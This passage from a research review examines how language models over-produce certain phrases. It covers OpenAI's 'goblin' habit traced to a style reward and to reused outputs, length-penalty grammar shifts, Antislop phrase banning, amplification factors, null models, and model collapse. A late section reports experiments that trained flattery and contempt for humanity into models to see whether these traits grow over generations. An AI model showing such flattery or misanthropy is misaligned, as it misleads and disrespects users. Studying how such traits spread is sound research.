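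The instructions explain part of this difference, since a playful persona can be expected to use more whimsical metaphors. To find out what else contributed, OpenAI used its coding tool, Codex, to compare reinforcement learning outputs that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same tasks that did not. One reward, designed to encourage the Nerdy style, stood out because it gave higher scores to the outputs with the creature words in 76.2% of the audited datasets.

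The 76.2% is a share of datasets. OpenAI does not report how much higher the scores were or what penalty for drift it used, so the formula can't predict how far the habit should have spread. But the audit did find the necessary condition for that spread, a consistent scoring advantage for a word that nobody had set out to reward.

The habit also spread to responses without the Nerdy instructions, although the reward applied only with them. During training, mentions of goblins rose by nearly the same proportion in both settings. For example, if they had tripled from 3 to 9 in 1,000 Nerdy responses, they would also have almost tripled elsewhere, from a much lower level. The ideal formula does not predict this, because it applies to each prompt separately and changes nothing where there is no reward. But a real model uses the same parameters for all prompts, so training it to mention goblins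 in one setting can make it more likely to mention them in others.

OpenAI describes a loop that could have strengthened the effect:

1. Training rewards a playful style.
2. Some of the rewarded outputs contain a distinctive word.
3. The word becomes more frequent in the outputs that the model produces during training.
4. Developers use some of those outputs as examples for SFT.
5. The model becomes still more likely to produce the word.

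A search of GPT-5.5's supervised fine-tuning data found many examples containing "goblin" and "gremlin". It also found that "raccoon", "troll", "ogre" and "pigeon" had become verbal tics, while most uses of "frog" were justified.

In March 2026, OpenAI withdrew the Nerdy personality, and mentions of goblins fell. OpenAI also removed the reward that favoured the creatures and filtered training data that contained the words. These changes came too late for GPT-5.5, which had started training before anyone found the cause. GPT-5.5 never had a Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4 did. OpenAI added an instruction to suppress these mentions when GPT-5.5 is used in Codex.

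The habit persisted in GPT-5.5, so it no longer depended on the personality's instructions. This persistence is consistent with the loop. OpenAI does not report training a model without the reward or without the examples, so how much each contributed is unknown.

### When training favours what is rare

Goblins were presumably uncommon in the training corpus, and the word pairs that recent models overuse are even rarer. In *Why is AI-generated language so hard to understand?*, Clark, Martin and Mahowald (2026) studied nine recent models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Z.ai and Moonshot AI, along with five small open models. They collected casual conversations, coding sessions and school essays, and measured how often these contained features that make sentences harder to read, including word pairs that never occur in a large reference collection, nouns used as verbs ("calendar it"), and inanimate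 subjects with verbs that normally need a living subject (a conversation "eating its own tail").

All nine recent models used rare word pairs and these inanimate subjects more often than people did. Both comparisons with people use only the essays, and the human essays were 2,934 highly scored ones by American school students. Adult writers might use rare word pairs more often than these students. The reference collections also stand in for the models' training data, so the results do not give a true amplification factor.

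As a second comparison, Clark and colleagues had a program translate each sentence into Japanese and back, which changes the wording but roughly preserves the meaning. In almost every case, the recent models' text contained fewer rare pairs after translation. Vanmassenhove and colleagues found that translation systems use common words more often, so some drop is likely for any text. But the drop was small or absent for the Llama models and the base version of Olmo 3. Within the Olmo family, it was larger for the instruction-tuned model and largest for the reasoning model, which suggests that the extra rare pairs come from post-training.

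Clark and colleagues suspect that training puts pressure on models to be brief. Training on mathematics and code rewards correct answers whether or not the text is easy to read, and length limits favour saying more in fewer words. Training on human feedback is a less likely source of this pressure, since earlier research found that it tends to reward longer answers.

They tested the idea on Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small model that had to turn structured descriptions of events into sentences. The reward was 1 for a correct, well-formed sentence, minus a penalty *λ* for each token. Many of the sentences had two correct forms, such as "knew the answer was wrong" and "knew that the answer was wrong". The reward formula predicts that training multiplies the odds of the shorter form by

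exp(*λ* × tokens saved ÷ *β*)

With the highest penalty of 0.1 per token and a *β* of 0.04, saving one token multiplies the odds of the short form by e^2.5, or about 12. A short form that the model had used 20% of the time would rise to 75%.

The short forms became more common as the length penalty rose, gradually with the drift penalty and abruptly without it. When *β* was zero, which removed the drift penalty, any length penalty made the model omit "that" in over 98% of its correct sentences of the trained types, whereas people include or omit it depending on the context.

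Runs with neither penalty were less predictable. The model ended up using the short form anywhere from 0% to 100% of the time, depending on the random seed, although neither form earned a higher reward. Without a penalty for drift, training can turn a pattern into a fixed habit by chance, so a habit does not prove that the pattern earned a higher reward.

The preference for brevity carried over to similar sentences not used in training, such as "was sure (that) the door was locked". Of the four unrelated constructions that Clark and colleagues tested, only one shifted, from "the roof of the old house" to "the old house's roof", and only without the drift penalty. The experiment shows that a length penalty can change grammar, but not that such a penalty causes the rare word pairs in the large models. The trend is also not inevitable. Claude Opus 5.5 scored lower than its predecessor, Opus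 5, in 19 of 21 comparisons of the difficult features.

These findings limit the claim that models amplify what is already frequent, because a reward can favour any option. The claim fits greedy decoding, low temperatures and typicality bias, which all favour options to which a model already assigns a high probability. For example, one wording might have a probability of 90% and an equally useful but shorter one 10%. A typicality bias with an exponent of 1.3 would reduce the shorter wording to 5%. If brevity also gave it a reward advantage of 3*β*, its share would rise to 54%, making it the more common wording despite its rarity in the training text.

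## How large the factors are for phrases and templates, and what they are compared with

Post-training can make even rare wordings common, and published factors for single words and phrases range from about 3 to more than 85,000. These factors aren't directly comparable, because some researchers compare a model's output with human continuations of the same documents and others with a general list of word frequencies. The choice of baseline can change a factor a hundredfold or more.

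### Measured factors

In *Literary Non-Style in LLM-Generated Text*, Massaro (2026) counted runs of words in 8 million tokens each of human writing and text from various models. "One of the most" occurred 2,787 times in the model text and 870 times in the human text, a factor of 3.2. Repeats made up 31% of four-word runs in the model text and 11% in the human text, a factor of 2.8. The factor for word pairs was only 1.1, so it grows with the length of the run, as rep-n factors do. Massaro drew the human text at random, without matching it to the models' prompts, so the two collections may differ in subject and genre.

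Milička, Marklová and Cvrček matched the texts more closely in *AI Brown and AI Koditex* (2025). They had models continue the first 500 words of each text in BE21, a collection of 500 British texts in many genres. "Testament to" occurred 222 times per million words in the continuations and 7 times per million in BE21, a factor of about 32. Instruction-tuned models from several companies often used the longer phrase "a testament to the", while base models used it rarely or never.

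BE21 contains only about a million words, so the rate of 7 per million comes from about seven occurrences. A true rate from 3 to 14 per million could easily have produced that count, which puts the factor between about 15 and 79. The phrase "a testament to the" occurred 163 times per million words in the model text and never in BE21, so its factor can't be calculated exactly. A phrase with a true rate of 3 per million has a 5% chance of being absent from a million words, so the factor is probably above 50.

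In *Antislop*, Paech, Roush and colleagues (2025) searched for the patterns a model overuses most. They had Gemma 3 12B, an open Google model, respond to 2,000 creative writing prompts, and divided each pattern's frequency in these stories by its frequency in human text. They compared single words with a general list of English word frequencies, and longer runs of words with a collection of stories from Reddit and books from Project Gutenberg, an archive of mostly old books. They removed function words before counting, so "heart hammered ribs" stands for phrases such as "her heart hammered against her ribs".

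Mahapatra compared how often 24 features of style, from headings to semicolons, appear in the output of 13 models and in training corpora. The table gives the averages across the models for five of these features.

| Pattern | Models | Comparison text | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| "One of the most" | Various | Human writing, equal in size | 3.2 |
| "Testament to" | 13, mostly instruction-tuned | BE21 | 32 |
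| "It's not X, it's Y" | Some of those tested | Human writing | 6.3 |
| "Felt profound sense" | Gemma 3 12B | Reddit stories and old books | 550 |
| "Heart hammered ribs" | Gemma 3 12B | Reddit stories and old books | 1,192 |
| "Shimmered" | Gemma 3 12B | General word list | 2,882 |
| "Elara" (a name) | Gemma 3 12B | General word list | 85,513 |
| Numbered lists | 13, base and tuned | The Pile or Dolma | 19 |
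| "Delve into" | 13, base and tuned | The Pile or Dolma | 37 |
| "In conclusion" | 13, base and tuned | The Pile or Dolma | 50 |
| Headings | 13, base and tuned | The Pile or Dolma | 169 |
| Semicolons | 13, base and tuned | The Pile or Dolma | 0.03 |

### Why some ratios are so extreme

The factor for "Elara" is so high mainly because the name is extremely rare in human text. If "Elara" made up one in every 1,000 words of Gemma's stories, its rate in the word list would be about one in 85 million. A story also repeats its main character's name many times, so a count per word includes repetition within each story as well as across stories.

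"Shimmered" is typical of fiction, but the word list covers writing of all kinds. If novelists used the word 20 times as often as people in general, its factor against novels would be 144 instead of 2,882. The comparison is better for the three-word runs, because both sets of text are mostly fiction. But old books may lack the clichés of recent fiction, which would inflate these factors too.

Paech and colleagues also report the highest ratios out of a very large number of patterns. Some of those patterns were probably unusually rare in the human sample by chance, and a new sample would give them lower factors. They had a reason to test "It's not X, it's Y" whatever its ratio, because it is a well-known mark of AI writing, and its factor was only 6.3.

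One model can account for most of an average over several models. In the Czech half of their project, Milička and colleagues found "a to je to" ("and that is the") 346 times per million words of model text, while the most common four-word sequence in human Czech occurred 15 times per million. One version of Gemini, which tended to repeat itself in loops in Czech, wrote 81% of the occurrences of "a to je to". Another sequence, the Czech word for "against" four times in a row, occurred more than 1,000 times because a different version of Gemini got stuck repeating the word in a single text.

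### How Antislop finds and removes phrases

Antislop turns the most overused patterns into a list of up to 8,000 banned words and phrases. Each model needs its own list, because different model families overuse different phrases.

Banning single tokens causes problems because words share them. If a model splits "catatonic" into "cat" and "atonic", a ban on its first token also blocks every other word that starts with "cat". The Antislop sampler instead waits until a whole banned phrase has appeared. It then returns to the phrase's first token, multiplies that token's probability by

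10^(−10*s*)

and draws again. The setting *s* ranges from 0, which changes nothing, to 1, which is in effect a complete ban.

Intermediate settings allow a banned word where nothing else fits. Suppose a user asks for an essay on tapestry weaving, and the model gives "tapestry" a probability of 99% and the runner-up, "mural", 0.05%. With *s* at 0.2, the sampler divides the probability of "tapestry" by 100, to 0.99%. It then discards every token with less than a tenth of the top token's probability. That rules out "mural", so the model writes "tapestry". In a story where several other words fit nearly as well, the same setting would usually remove "tapestry".

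At full strength, the sampler removed every occurrence of the banned patterns without lowering the writing scores GPT-5 assigned. But it backtracked so often that generation slowed by 69% with 1,000 patterns and by 96% with 8,000.

To avoid this cost, Paech and colleagues train the change into the model. Whenever the sampler goes back, it records the text so far, the rejected token (such as "Elara") and several acceptable alternatives (such as "Nadia" and "Freya"). For each alternative, the training loss includes a weighted version of

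log(1 + exp(*m* − Δ))

where Δ is the alternative's lead over the rejected token in the model's scores and *m* is the intended lead. The weight falls to zero once Δ reaches *m*, so training stops pushing the tokens further apart. Additional penalties keep the scores near their original values, with more freedom for the rejected token and its alternatives than for the rest of the vocabulary.

With 8,000 banned patterns, this training removed 83% of their occurrences from Gemma's stories and hardly changed the writing score, which went from 67.8 to 67.5. DPO on the same examples removed 81% but lowered the score to 54.6. With 2,000 banned patterns, this training removed 92%.

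If "heart hammered ribs" became 90% less common, its factor would still be 119, far above the human rate. A complete ban reduces the factor to 0, even for phrases that people sometimes use. After the training, the models' vocabulary was 95% to 102% as varied as before, so they may overuse some of the replacement phrases.

### Sentence templates and where they come from

A model can repeat a sentence pattern while changing all the words. In *Detection and Measurement of Syntactic Templates in Generated Text*, Shaib, Elazar and colleagues (2024) replaced each word with its part of speech and called the most frequent sequences templates. For example, "a romantic comedy about a corporate executive" and "a humorous insight into the perceived class" both follow the sequence article, adjective, noun, preposition, article, adjective, noun.

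They then checked whether the templates in the output of OLMo-7B Instruct were common in its pretraining data, Dolma. They listed the 50,000 most frequent sequences of six parts of speech in a 10-billion-token sample of Dolma. The list contained 75% of the model's templates, but 34% of a random selection of other sequences. The median template ranked about 338th in Dolma, compared with 9,651st for the other sequences. The model also learned early in pretraining to predict text that fits the templates.

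This is good evidence that the templates originate in pretraining rather than fine-tuning, but it doesn't show amplification. If a template makes up 0.1% of the sequences in Dolma, it is on the list whether the model produces it 0.1% of the time (a factor of 1) or 1% of the time (a factor of 10). A model that matched the corpus's frequencies perfectly would have the same most frequent templates as the corpus, so nearly all of them would be on the list.

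Measuring amplification requires comparing rates. Shaib and colleagues do this for summaries, but they compare model output with human-written summaries instead of Dolma, OLMo's training data. The table shows the results for OLMo under greedy decoding.

| Subject of the summaries | Texts with a template: OLMo / human | Templates per word: OLMo / human | Factor per word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 97% / 46% | 0.041 / 0.040 | 1.0 |
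| News | 91% / 36% | 0.025 / 0.013 | 1.9 |
| Medical studies | 74% / 83% | 0.030 / 0.049 | 0.6 |

OLMo's summaries of film reviews were 2.1 times as likely as human ones to contain a template, but they were also longer, which left more room for templates, and the difference disappears when templates are counted per word. For medical studies, OLMo used fewer templates than people did, because human summaries of these studies are so formulaic. Some other models clearly used more templates than people. Llama 3 70B, for instance, used 3.8 times as many per word when summarizing film reviews.

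### Ratios against a training corpus

Mahapatra's denominators come from whole corpora, but all 15 prompts were requests for expository essays, such as an analysis of the causes of climate change or a discussion of the ethics of genetic engineering. Each model wrote 1,000 texts in response.

The possible error has a simple upper limit. Let *s* be the share of the corpus that consists of such essays, *e* the pattern's rate in them and *r* its rate in all other text. A model that matched frequencies perfectly would use the pattern at rate *e* when asked for an essay. Its factor against the whole corpus would be

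*e* ÷ [*se* + (1 − *s*)*r*]

which is at most 1/*s*, the value when the pattern occurs only in essays. If 2% of the corpus were essays (an invented figure), a perfect model could therefore have a factor of 50 for "in conclusion", the average in the table. Mahapatra considers this mismatch the main source of the large factors but does not measure its contribution.

The choice of corpus can matter even more. Headings make up 0.034% of the Pile sample but only 0.000042% of the Dolma sample, an 800-fold difference. The instruction-tuned version of OLMo has a factor of 2,097 for headings when its output is compared with Dolma, but the factor would be 2.6 against the Pile. If the Dolma sample was as long as the Pile sample, at about 30 million tokens, it contained only about 13 headings. Mahapatra used the Pile in place of all training data that was unavailable, and a different corpus could have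 changed the factors for those models greatly.

The OLMo result also accounts for most of the average factor of 169 for headings. The average for the other 12 models is about 8.

Mahapatra compares four pairs of base and instruction-tuned models and concludes that post-training does not make their style diverge further from human style. The table shows the average factor over the 24 features.

| Model | Base | Instruction-tuned | *p*-value |
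|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 1B | 8.1 | 104.6 | 0.26 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 4.0 | 10.9 | 0.26 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 12.4 | 10.6 | 0.89 |
| Mistral 7B | 2.9 | 7.0 | 0.46 |

None of the differences is statistically significant, but post-training may still have an effect. The average rose in three of the four pairs. OLMo's rose 13-fold, and even that increase was not significant, probably because the factors vary so much from one feature to another. Four pairs are also too few to test for an effect by counting rises and falls. If post-training had no effect, all four averages would still move in the same direction one time in eight, so even four rises would not have met the usual 5% threshold. The Mistral pair also combines two different releases of the model.

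Mahapatra also trained a small base model on part of the Pile and compared its output with text from the same corpus. The paper's summary reports an average factor of 0.63 for this model, while the features listed for it average about 1.1. The model used "landscape" 19 times as often as the comparison text and never used headings, but it did not overuse the features in general. This is consistent with frequency matching, although such a small model may not have written the essays it was prompted to write.

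A model can also have a factor near 1 and still write badly. Mahapatra trained another version with a strong bonus for spreading out its probabilities. Its average factor was 0.78, closer to 1 than any commercial model's in the test, but its perplexity was 787, compared with 48 after ordinary training.

### What happens when the comparison matches the prompt

An experiment with images shows how much of an apparent excess can come from a poor match. Seshadri, Singh and Elazar (2023), in *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation*, studied Stable Diffusion 1.4, an image generator with public training data. They generated pictures for 62 occupations using four short prompts, such as "A photo of the face of an engineer", and had a program label each person's apparent gender. For each occupation, they calculated

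amplification = |*G* − 50| − |*T* − 50|

where *G* is the percentage of women in the generated pictures and *T* the percentage in the training pictures. The result is positive if the generated pictures are further from an even split.

The average amplification was 12.57 percentage points when the output was compared with training pictures whose captions mentioned the occupation. But nearly 60% of those captions also stated the person's gender, and the prompts never did. Captions tend to mention gender when it is unexpected. For mechanics, 68% of the captions for women mentioned gender, compared with 30% of those for men.

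In one example, women made up 10% of the generated pictures of engineers, the same share as in the training pictures of engineers whose captions did not mention gender. The model had correctly learned what engineers look like under such captions. Amplification appears strong only when the generated pictures are compared with all the training pictures of engineers, 25% of which showed women.

The captions differed from the prompts in other ways too. "President" in a caption could mean the head of a company or a local association, while the model treated the word in a prompt as meaning a head of state. So the researchers also selected the captions most similar in meaning to each prompt. Finally, they removed the mismatch altogether by using the training captions as prompts.

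| Training captions compared | Prompts | Amplification (points) |
|---|---|---|
| All that mention the occupation | Standard | 12.57 |
| Those without gender words | Standard | 8.66 |
| Those most similar to the prompt | Standard | 6.76 |
| Similar and without gender words | Standard | 4.35 |
| All that mention the occupation | The same captions | 0.68 |
| Those without gender words | The same captions | 2.05 |

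Better matching removed about two thirds of the apparent amplification, and using identical text removed most of the rest. The 0.68 figure is somewhat too favourable, because a model given "female mechanic" can hardly get the gender wrong. The 2.05 for captions without gender words is a fairer estimate of what remains.

The remaining excess also depended on the prompt. With similar captions and no gender words, it was 1.11 points for "A photo of the face of" and 8.72 for "A portrait photo of". Seshadri and colleagues suspect that further mismatches account for some of it. Their results show only that the model added little to the skew in the matching part of its training data, and users still see few female engineers in the pictures.

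### Book reviews, code and climate solutions

Researchers can avoid much of this problem by giving people and models the same task. In *Generative Monoculture in Large Language Models*, Wu, Black and Chandrasekaran (2024) took 742 books with ten reviews each from the website Goodreads and had models write up to ten reviews of each book. A classifier labelled every review positive or negative. The models' developers do not publish a full list of training sources, so the researchers presumed that the models had trained on Goodreads reviews.

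The table shows the share of books whose reviews average above 0.95, where 1 means positive. A book with ten or fewer reviews reaches that level only if all of them are positive. The last column shows the chance of a positive review that would produce this share if every book had the same chance.

| Reviewer | Books with only positive reviews | Factor | Implied share of positive reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
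| People | 2.8% | – | 70% |
| Llama 2 13B, base | 5.9% | 2.1 | 75% |
| Vicuna 13B | 44.7% | 16 | 92% |
| Llama 2 13B Chat | 82.1% | 29 | 98% |

Vicuna is Llama 2 with supervised fine-tuning, while the Chat version was also trained on human feedback. The base model was by far the closest to the human reviews, which suggests that most of the excess arose in post-training. The Chat model's figure was measured at a temperature of 1.2, so a low temperature cannot explain it. Asking the Chat model to write as a particular person lowered its figure to 58.1%.

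The threshold makes the change look larger than it is for single reviews. When the share of positive reviews rises from 70% to 98%, it grows by a factor of only 1.4, but the chance of ten positive reviews in a row grows 29-fold. People like some books more than others, so the implied shares are only a rough guide.

Wu and colleagues compared 20 correct human solutions to each of 100 easy programming problems with at least 20 correct solutions from GPT-4 or Claude 3 Sonnet. Leaving out wrong answers matters because correct programs probably resemble one another more than incorrect ones do. A plagiarism detector found no similarity among the human solutions to any problem, but very high similarity among each model's solutions. The models also used a narrower range of algorithms. Some of this narrowing is useful, since the models' programs tended to run faster and use less memory.

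Peter, Simperl and Devlin (2026), in *Narrowing the Horizon*, compared models with their base versions instead of with people. They asked models from eight families for a solution to climate change, using 64 wordings of the question and 50 answers per wording, and sorted the proposals into 48 topics. After post-training, models mentioned renewable energy more often and nuclear energy, political change and alternative economic systems less often. In a second test on poverty and homelessness, post-trained models mentioned universal basic income more often and reforms aimed at landlords less often.

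For renewable energy, the study reports a log-odds ratio of 3.8 between large post-trained models and smaller base models. Peter and colleagues describe this as making the topic about 44.7 times more likely to appear, but 44.7 is e^3.8, which is a ratio of odds rather than probabilities. If the base models mentioned renewable energy in 20% of their answers, this ratio would mean the larger models mentioned it in 92%, or 4.6 times as often. The larger models also had 27 to 80 billion parameters, while the base models had about 8 billion, so the ratio combines the effects of post-training and size.

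Comparing both versions on the same questions removes the mismatch in context, but it measures only the change after pretraining, not the base model's own factor. Peter and colleagues expect their method to understate the loss of variety relative to human opinion. The method could also overstate that loss, because base models tend to produce text that is too varied.

### Every comparison assumes a null model

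A null model describes the results one would expect if the effect under study were absent. In *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026), Jo, Garg and Raghavan argue that the choice of null model can determine whether language models appear to agree with each other too much. They studied agreement between models on exam questions, but the same problem arises when comparing a pattern's rate in model output with its rate in training data.

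If two models with accuracies *p*₁ and *p*₂ make their mistakes independently, they should both be right or both be wrong on this share of questions:

*p*₁*p*₂ + (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂)

If two models are each right 80% of the time and their errors are independent, they should both be right or both be wrong on 68% of questions. But if half the questions are so easy that both models always answer them correctly, and each model is right on 60% of the rest, each is still right 80% of the time overall. They then agree on all the easy questions and 52% of the hard ones, or 76% in total, although neither has influenced the other. Under a null model that ignores difficulty, the extra 8 points would count as evidence of excessive similarity.

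Jo and colleagues reanalysed the answers of 72 models to 14,042 questions and of 451 models to 11,994 questions. Accounting for difficulty greatly reduced the excess agreement, which became slightly negative for some pairs of models.

The result also depended on which models the researchers included. They had to estimate difficulty from the models' answers, so a question looked hard if a group of similar models all failed it. When they analysed OpenAI's models alone, they found little excess agreement. The excess reappeared as they added more models from other developers, because some of those models could answer the questions that had looked hard.

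They also prove that a sufficiently flexible null model can explain any agreement between models, however similar the models are. It can do this by assigning each question a hidden property that determines exactly which models get it right.

An amplification factor involves the same choice, because the comparison text represents what a model without amplification would have written. If the comparison text is the whole corpus, ordinary differences in genre count as amplification. If it includes only essays with as many headings as the model's, the factor for headings is 1 however much the model amplifies them. Researchers can avoid both errors by choosing text that fits what the prompt asks for, without using any feature of the output.

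### What a sound measurement must hold fixed

The context, the length of the texts and the way of counting have to be the same for the model and the comparison text. For a base model with a public corpus, a suitable procedure would be:

1. Set aside documents from the same sources as the corpus before training, and give the model the opening of each one.
2. Cut the model's continuation and the human one to the same length.
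3. Sample at a temperature of 1 without top-k or top-p, and then vary only the decoding method.
4. Use one half of the documents to find overused patterns and the other half to measure their factors.
5. Count how many texts contain each pattern as well as how often it occurs per million words, so that one looping text cannot dominate the result.

Repeating the test on the tuned version of the same model, with the same prompts and decoding method, would measure the effect of post-training. For a chatbot, it is better to compare the output with human answers to the same questions, but this gives the factor relative to the training corpus only if the answers come from that corpus.

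Rare phrases also require a large amount of human text. If a pattern occurs *a* times in the output and *b* times in the comparison text, and the occurrences are independent, the 95% range for the factor extends from the estimate divided by *k* to the estimate multiplied by *k*, where approximately

*k* = exp(1.96 × √(1/*a* + 1/*b*))

When *a* is large, seven occurrences in the comparison text give a *k* of 2.1, and 100 occurrences give 1.2. Finding 100 occurrences of a phrase as rare as "testament to" would take about 14 million words of human writing, or 14 collections the size of BE21.

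## What happens when models are trained on model output

A stock phrase that one model overuses can enter the next model's training data when people post model output on websites that developers later scrape. Developers also deliberately train models on text that other models wrote, as OpenAI did when it reused rewarded outputs that mentioned goblins. The next model then learns from text in which the phrase is already too common, and it may amplify it again.

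Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) estimate in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* that about 24% of the web pages a crawler can reach contained AI-generated or AI-edited text in August 2026. The share had risen by 8.1 percentage points a year since January 2025. It was lower on the most widely linked sites, at 11.6%. The share in training data may be quite different, because these figures count pages rather than words and developers filter what they scrape.

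### A pattern over several generations

Suppose 1% of human texts contain a pattern, and every model produces it three times as often as its training data does. A share *s* of each new model's training data is output from the previous model, and the rest is human text. If the pattern's rate in the current training data is *d*, its rate in the next model's training data is

(1 − *s*) × 1% + *s* × 3*d*

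The table follows the pattern when *s* is 20% and when it is 50%.

| Model | 20% model output: training data / output | 50% model output: training data / output |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 1.0% / 3.0% | 1.0% / 3.0% |
| 2nd | 1.4% / 4.2% | 2.0% / 6.0% |
| 3rd | 1.6% / 4.9% | 3.5% / 10.5% |
| 5th | 1.9% / 5.6% | 9.1% / 27.4% |
| 8th | 2.0% / 5.9% | 33.2% / 99.5% |

If model output makes up 20% of the training data, the pattern's rate settles at 2% in the training data and 6% in the output. At 50%, the rate keeps growing, and the ninth model would have to put the pattern in 151% of its texts. That is impossible, so the factor must fall at some point. In general, the rate settles only if the share *s* times the factor is less than 1. With a factor of 3, the share must be below one third.

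The assumption of a constant factor becomes less plausible as a pattern gets more common. The formula for preference training instead implies a constant odds ratio. An odds ratio of 3.06 also raises a rate of 1% to 3%. If 50% of the training data is model output, the pattern would then level off at 27% of the training data and 53% of the output, where the factor is just under 2. With 20% model output, the result would be nearly the same as with a constant factor. If the factor is 1, the rate stays at 1% on average, whatever the share of model output.

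The calculation also assumes that all the model text comes from models with the same habit. Different companies' models share some stock phrases, but if only one model overuses a phrase, text from the others would dilute it.

### Early work on feedback loops

Taori and Hashimoto (2022), in *Data Feedback Loops*, analysed this process before ChatGPT existed. In their setting, developers keep all the old data and add *m* new examples from people and *k* from the latest model in each round. The loop is stable if the models are consistently calibrated, which means that a model's output shows a pattern at nearly the same rate as its training data, whatever that rate is. If the gap is never more than *δ*, and does not grow as the dataset does, the output never differs from the human rate by more than

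*δ* × (*m* + *k*) ÷ *m*

This limit is 2*δ* if half the new data comes from the model and 5*δ* if 80% does. For example, a model that adds 2 percentage points to a pattern that starts at 1% would never exceed 5% in the first case. A model that triples every rate does not meet the condition, because the number of points it adds grows as the pattern spreads.

Taori and Hashimoto tested the idea on the imSitu photographs, using activities in which about 70% of the people were women. The first model labelled 90% of the people as women. After 16 rounds, the figure was 97% when the model labelled 80% of the new pictures and 95% when it labelled half. In activities with a male majority, the labels shifted towards men.

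They also had a small GPT-2 model complete sentences from the web, with 80% of the new completions in each round coming from the model. They counted quotation marks, because repetitive completions tended to be full of them. With top-p sampling, the average rose only from 0.4 to 0.6 per completion over 13 rounds. With beam search, it rose from 2.5 to 5.7, above the theory's limit, as estimated from the first model's error. When a model produces something less often than its training data does, that gap can grow too. The original text was toxic 23% of the time, and the first model's output 14.5%. After 13 rounds, the model's rate fell to 11.5% with beam search but did not change with sampling.

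### The loss of rare content

Two years later, Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, studied a harsher case, in which each model's output replaces most or all of the earlier data. They describe how successive models first lose rare content and eventually produce text with little variety and little resemblance to the original data, a process they call model collapse.

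Rare content can disappear even if every model learns its training data perfectly. If a pattern has probability *q*, a sample of *M* texts misses it with probability (1 − *q*)^*M*. A pattern found in one text in 10,000 therefore has a 37% chance of being absent from a sample of 10,000. A perfect learner trained on a sample without the pattern would give it a probability of zero, and no later model could recover it without human text. Frequency matching keeps a pattern's rate the same on average, but in any one run the pattern can become more common or vanish.

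Shumailov and colleagues fine-tuned OPT-125M, a small model from Meta, on Wikipedia articles. They had it continue passages from those articles, fine-tuned the next model on the continuations, and repeated the process. Later models wrote more text to which the first model assigned a high probability, but also some that it would almost never have written. A prompt about church towers led the ninth generation to list jackrabbits with tails of different colours. When the researchers kept a random 10% of the original data in each round, performance declined only slightly.

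The researchers added a repetition penalty to check whether repeated phrases caused the collapse, but the penalty made the later models worse. Because they generated the training text with beam search, the experiment does not show how quickly models would collapse if they were trained on plain samples of model output.

Later research on mixing in human data has been more reassuring. *Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 28 papers and found eight definitions of collapse. The most alarming results came from experiments that deleted all the earlier data after each round. When researchers instead added model output to the existing human text, the loss on human text stopped rising, in some cases while the human share shrank towards zero. Some researchers still count any lasting increase in the loss as collapse, and by that standard a fixed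 share of model output can cause collapse no matter how much human text accompanies it.

Schaeffer and colleagues also calculated how many generations it would take for repeated sampling alone to reduce a model to a single output. With a dataset the size of the web, it would take trillions. Rare content would disappear much sooner, which they consider a real risk of unknown size. A stable average loss doesn't rule out amplification either, because one overused phrase may have very little effect on it.

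Keeping old data also slows amplification. If the developers in the 50% example added small batches to a growing dataset instead of replacing it, the dataset would have to quadruple before the pattern's rate in it rose from 1% to 3%. The tipping point would still be a share of one third.

### Evidence against runaway growth

Chen, Hirota and colleagues (2024), in *Would Deep Generative Models Amplify Bias in Future Models?*, tested whether generated pictures make later models more biased. They replaced between 0% and 100% of the photographs in two captioned collections, in steps of 20 percentage points, with pictures Stable Diffusion generated from the same captions. The larger collection had about 2.8 million photographs. They then trained models to match pictures with text or to write captions.

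The effect depended on the measure. As the share of generated pictures rose, the matching model's performance gap between age groups widened, its gap between men and women narrowed in one test, and its gap between skin tones stayed the same. Half of the comparisons for this model showed no clear trend. Two captioning models were scored for skin-tone bias, or how much easier it is to guess a person's skin tone from a model's captions than from human ones. One model's score rose from 1.1 to 3.1 as the share of generated pictures rose. The other scored 2.2 both with no generated pictures and with only generated pictures.

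Chen and colleagues suggest that the original photographs may already have been as skewed as the generated ones, and that blurred faces in the generated pictures may have hidden people's gender or age. The human captions probably also limited amplification. Seshadri and colleagues found almost no amplification when they prompted an earlier version of the same generator with its own training captions, so the amplification factor in Chen and colleagues' experiment may have been close to 1.

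The study also covered only one round of replacement, and Chen and colleagues caution that their larger dataset was about 130 times smaller than the one used for the original version of the matching model. Their results show that generated data does not always increase bias, but they do not show what would happen over many rounds.

Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026), in *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, did follow many generations. ("Idempotent" means that repeating a step has no further effect.) They first fine-tuned a model on examples of one of seven traits, such as flattery, contempt for humanity or a superstitious belief in luck. Each model then produced training data for the next, in one of three designs:

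1. Chat models learned from the previous model's answers to requests for advice, starting from a fresh copy of the initial model each time.
2. Base models learned from documents that the previous model had written, also starting from a fresh copy.
3. Chat models went through repeated rounds of DPO without starting afresh. Each round trained the latest model to prefer its own answers to those of the initial model.

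GPT-4o-mini scored each trait from 1 to 100 based on answers to 12 questions. Roe and colleagues counted a run as amplification if the score in any cycle from the fourth onwards was at least 15 points above that of the first model trained on the trait.

In the document design, only 12 of 270 runs met this threshold. Amplification was also rare with chat answers, and it depended on small details. The belief in luck grew in some runs that started from 24 examples, but with 26 examples it faded almost to nothing by the sixth cycle. When the researchers repeated one of the runs where it had grown ten times from the same first model, changing only the random seeds, the belief did not grow in any of them. Flattery grew in five of ten such repeats, but in none when the researchers also retrained the first model. With more data per cycle, traits usually stayed at about the same level, in one test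 for at least 20 cycles.

When traits did grow in the first two designs, the text usually became less coherent. One model whose trait was a belief in luck ended up writing little except emojis.

Repeated DPO, by contrast, reliably amplified traits across a wide range of settings, and the answers stayed fairly coherent, although their sentences became shorter. Starting each round from the initial model mostly prevented the amplification. In the one exception, the score stopped rising after the second round. Continued training alone did not cause the amplification, because fine-tuning on chat answers without resetting the model did not reproduce it.

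The first two designs used no human text after the start, so even a factor slightly above 1 should have compounded. At 1.2 per cycle, a rare habit would become about six times as common in ten cycles. The steady scores therefore suggest a factor close to 1 for these traits. But the scores measure broad traits, so a stock phrase could spread from 1% to 10% of answers without changing them. Roe and colleagues also used small datasets, single-turn prompts and only two model families, and they warn that the results may not apply to large-scale pretraining.

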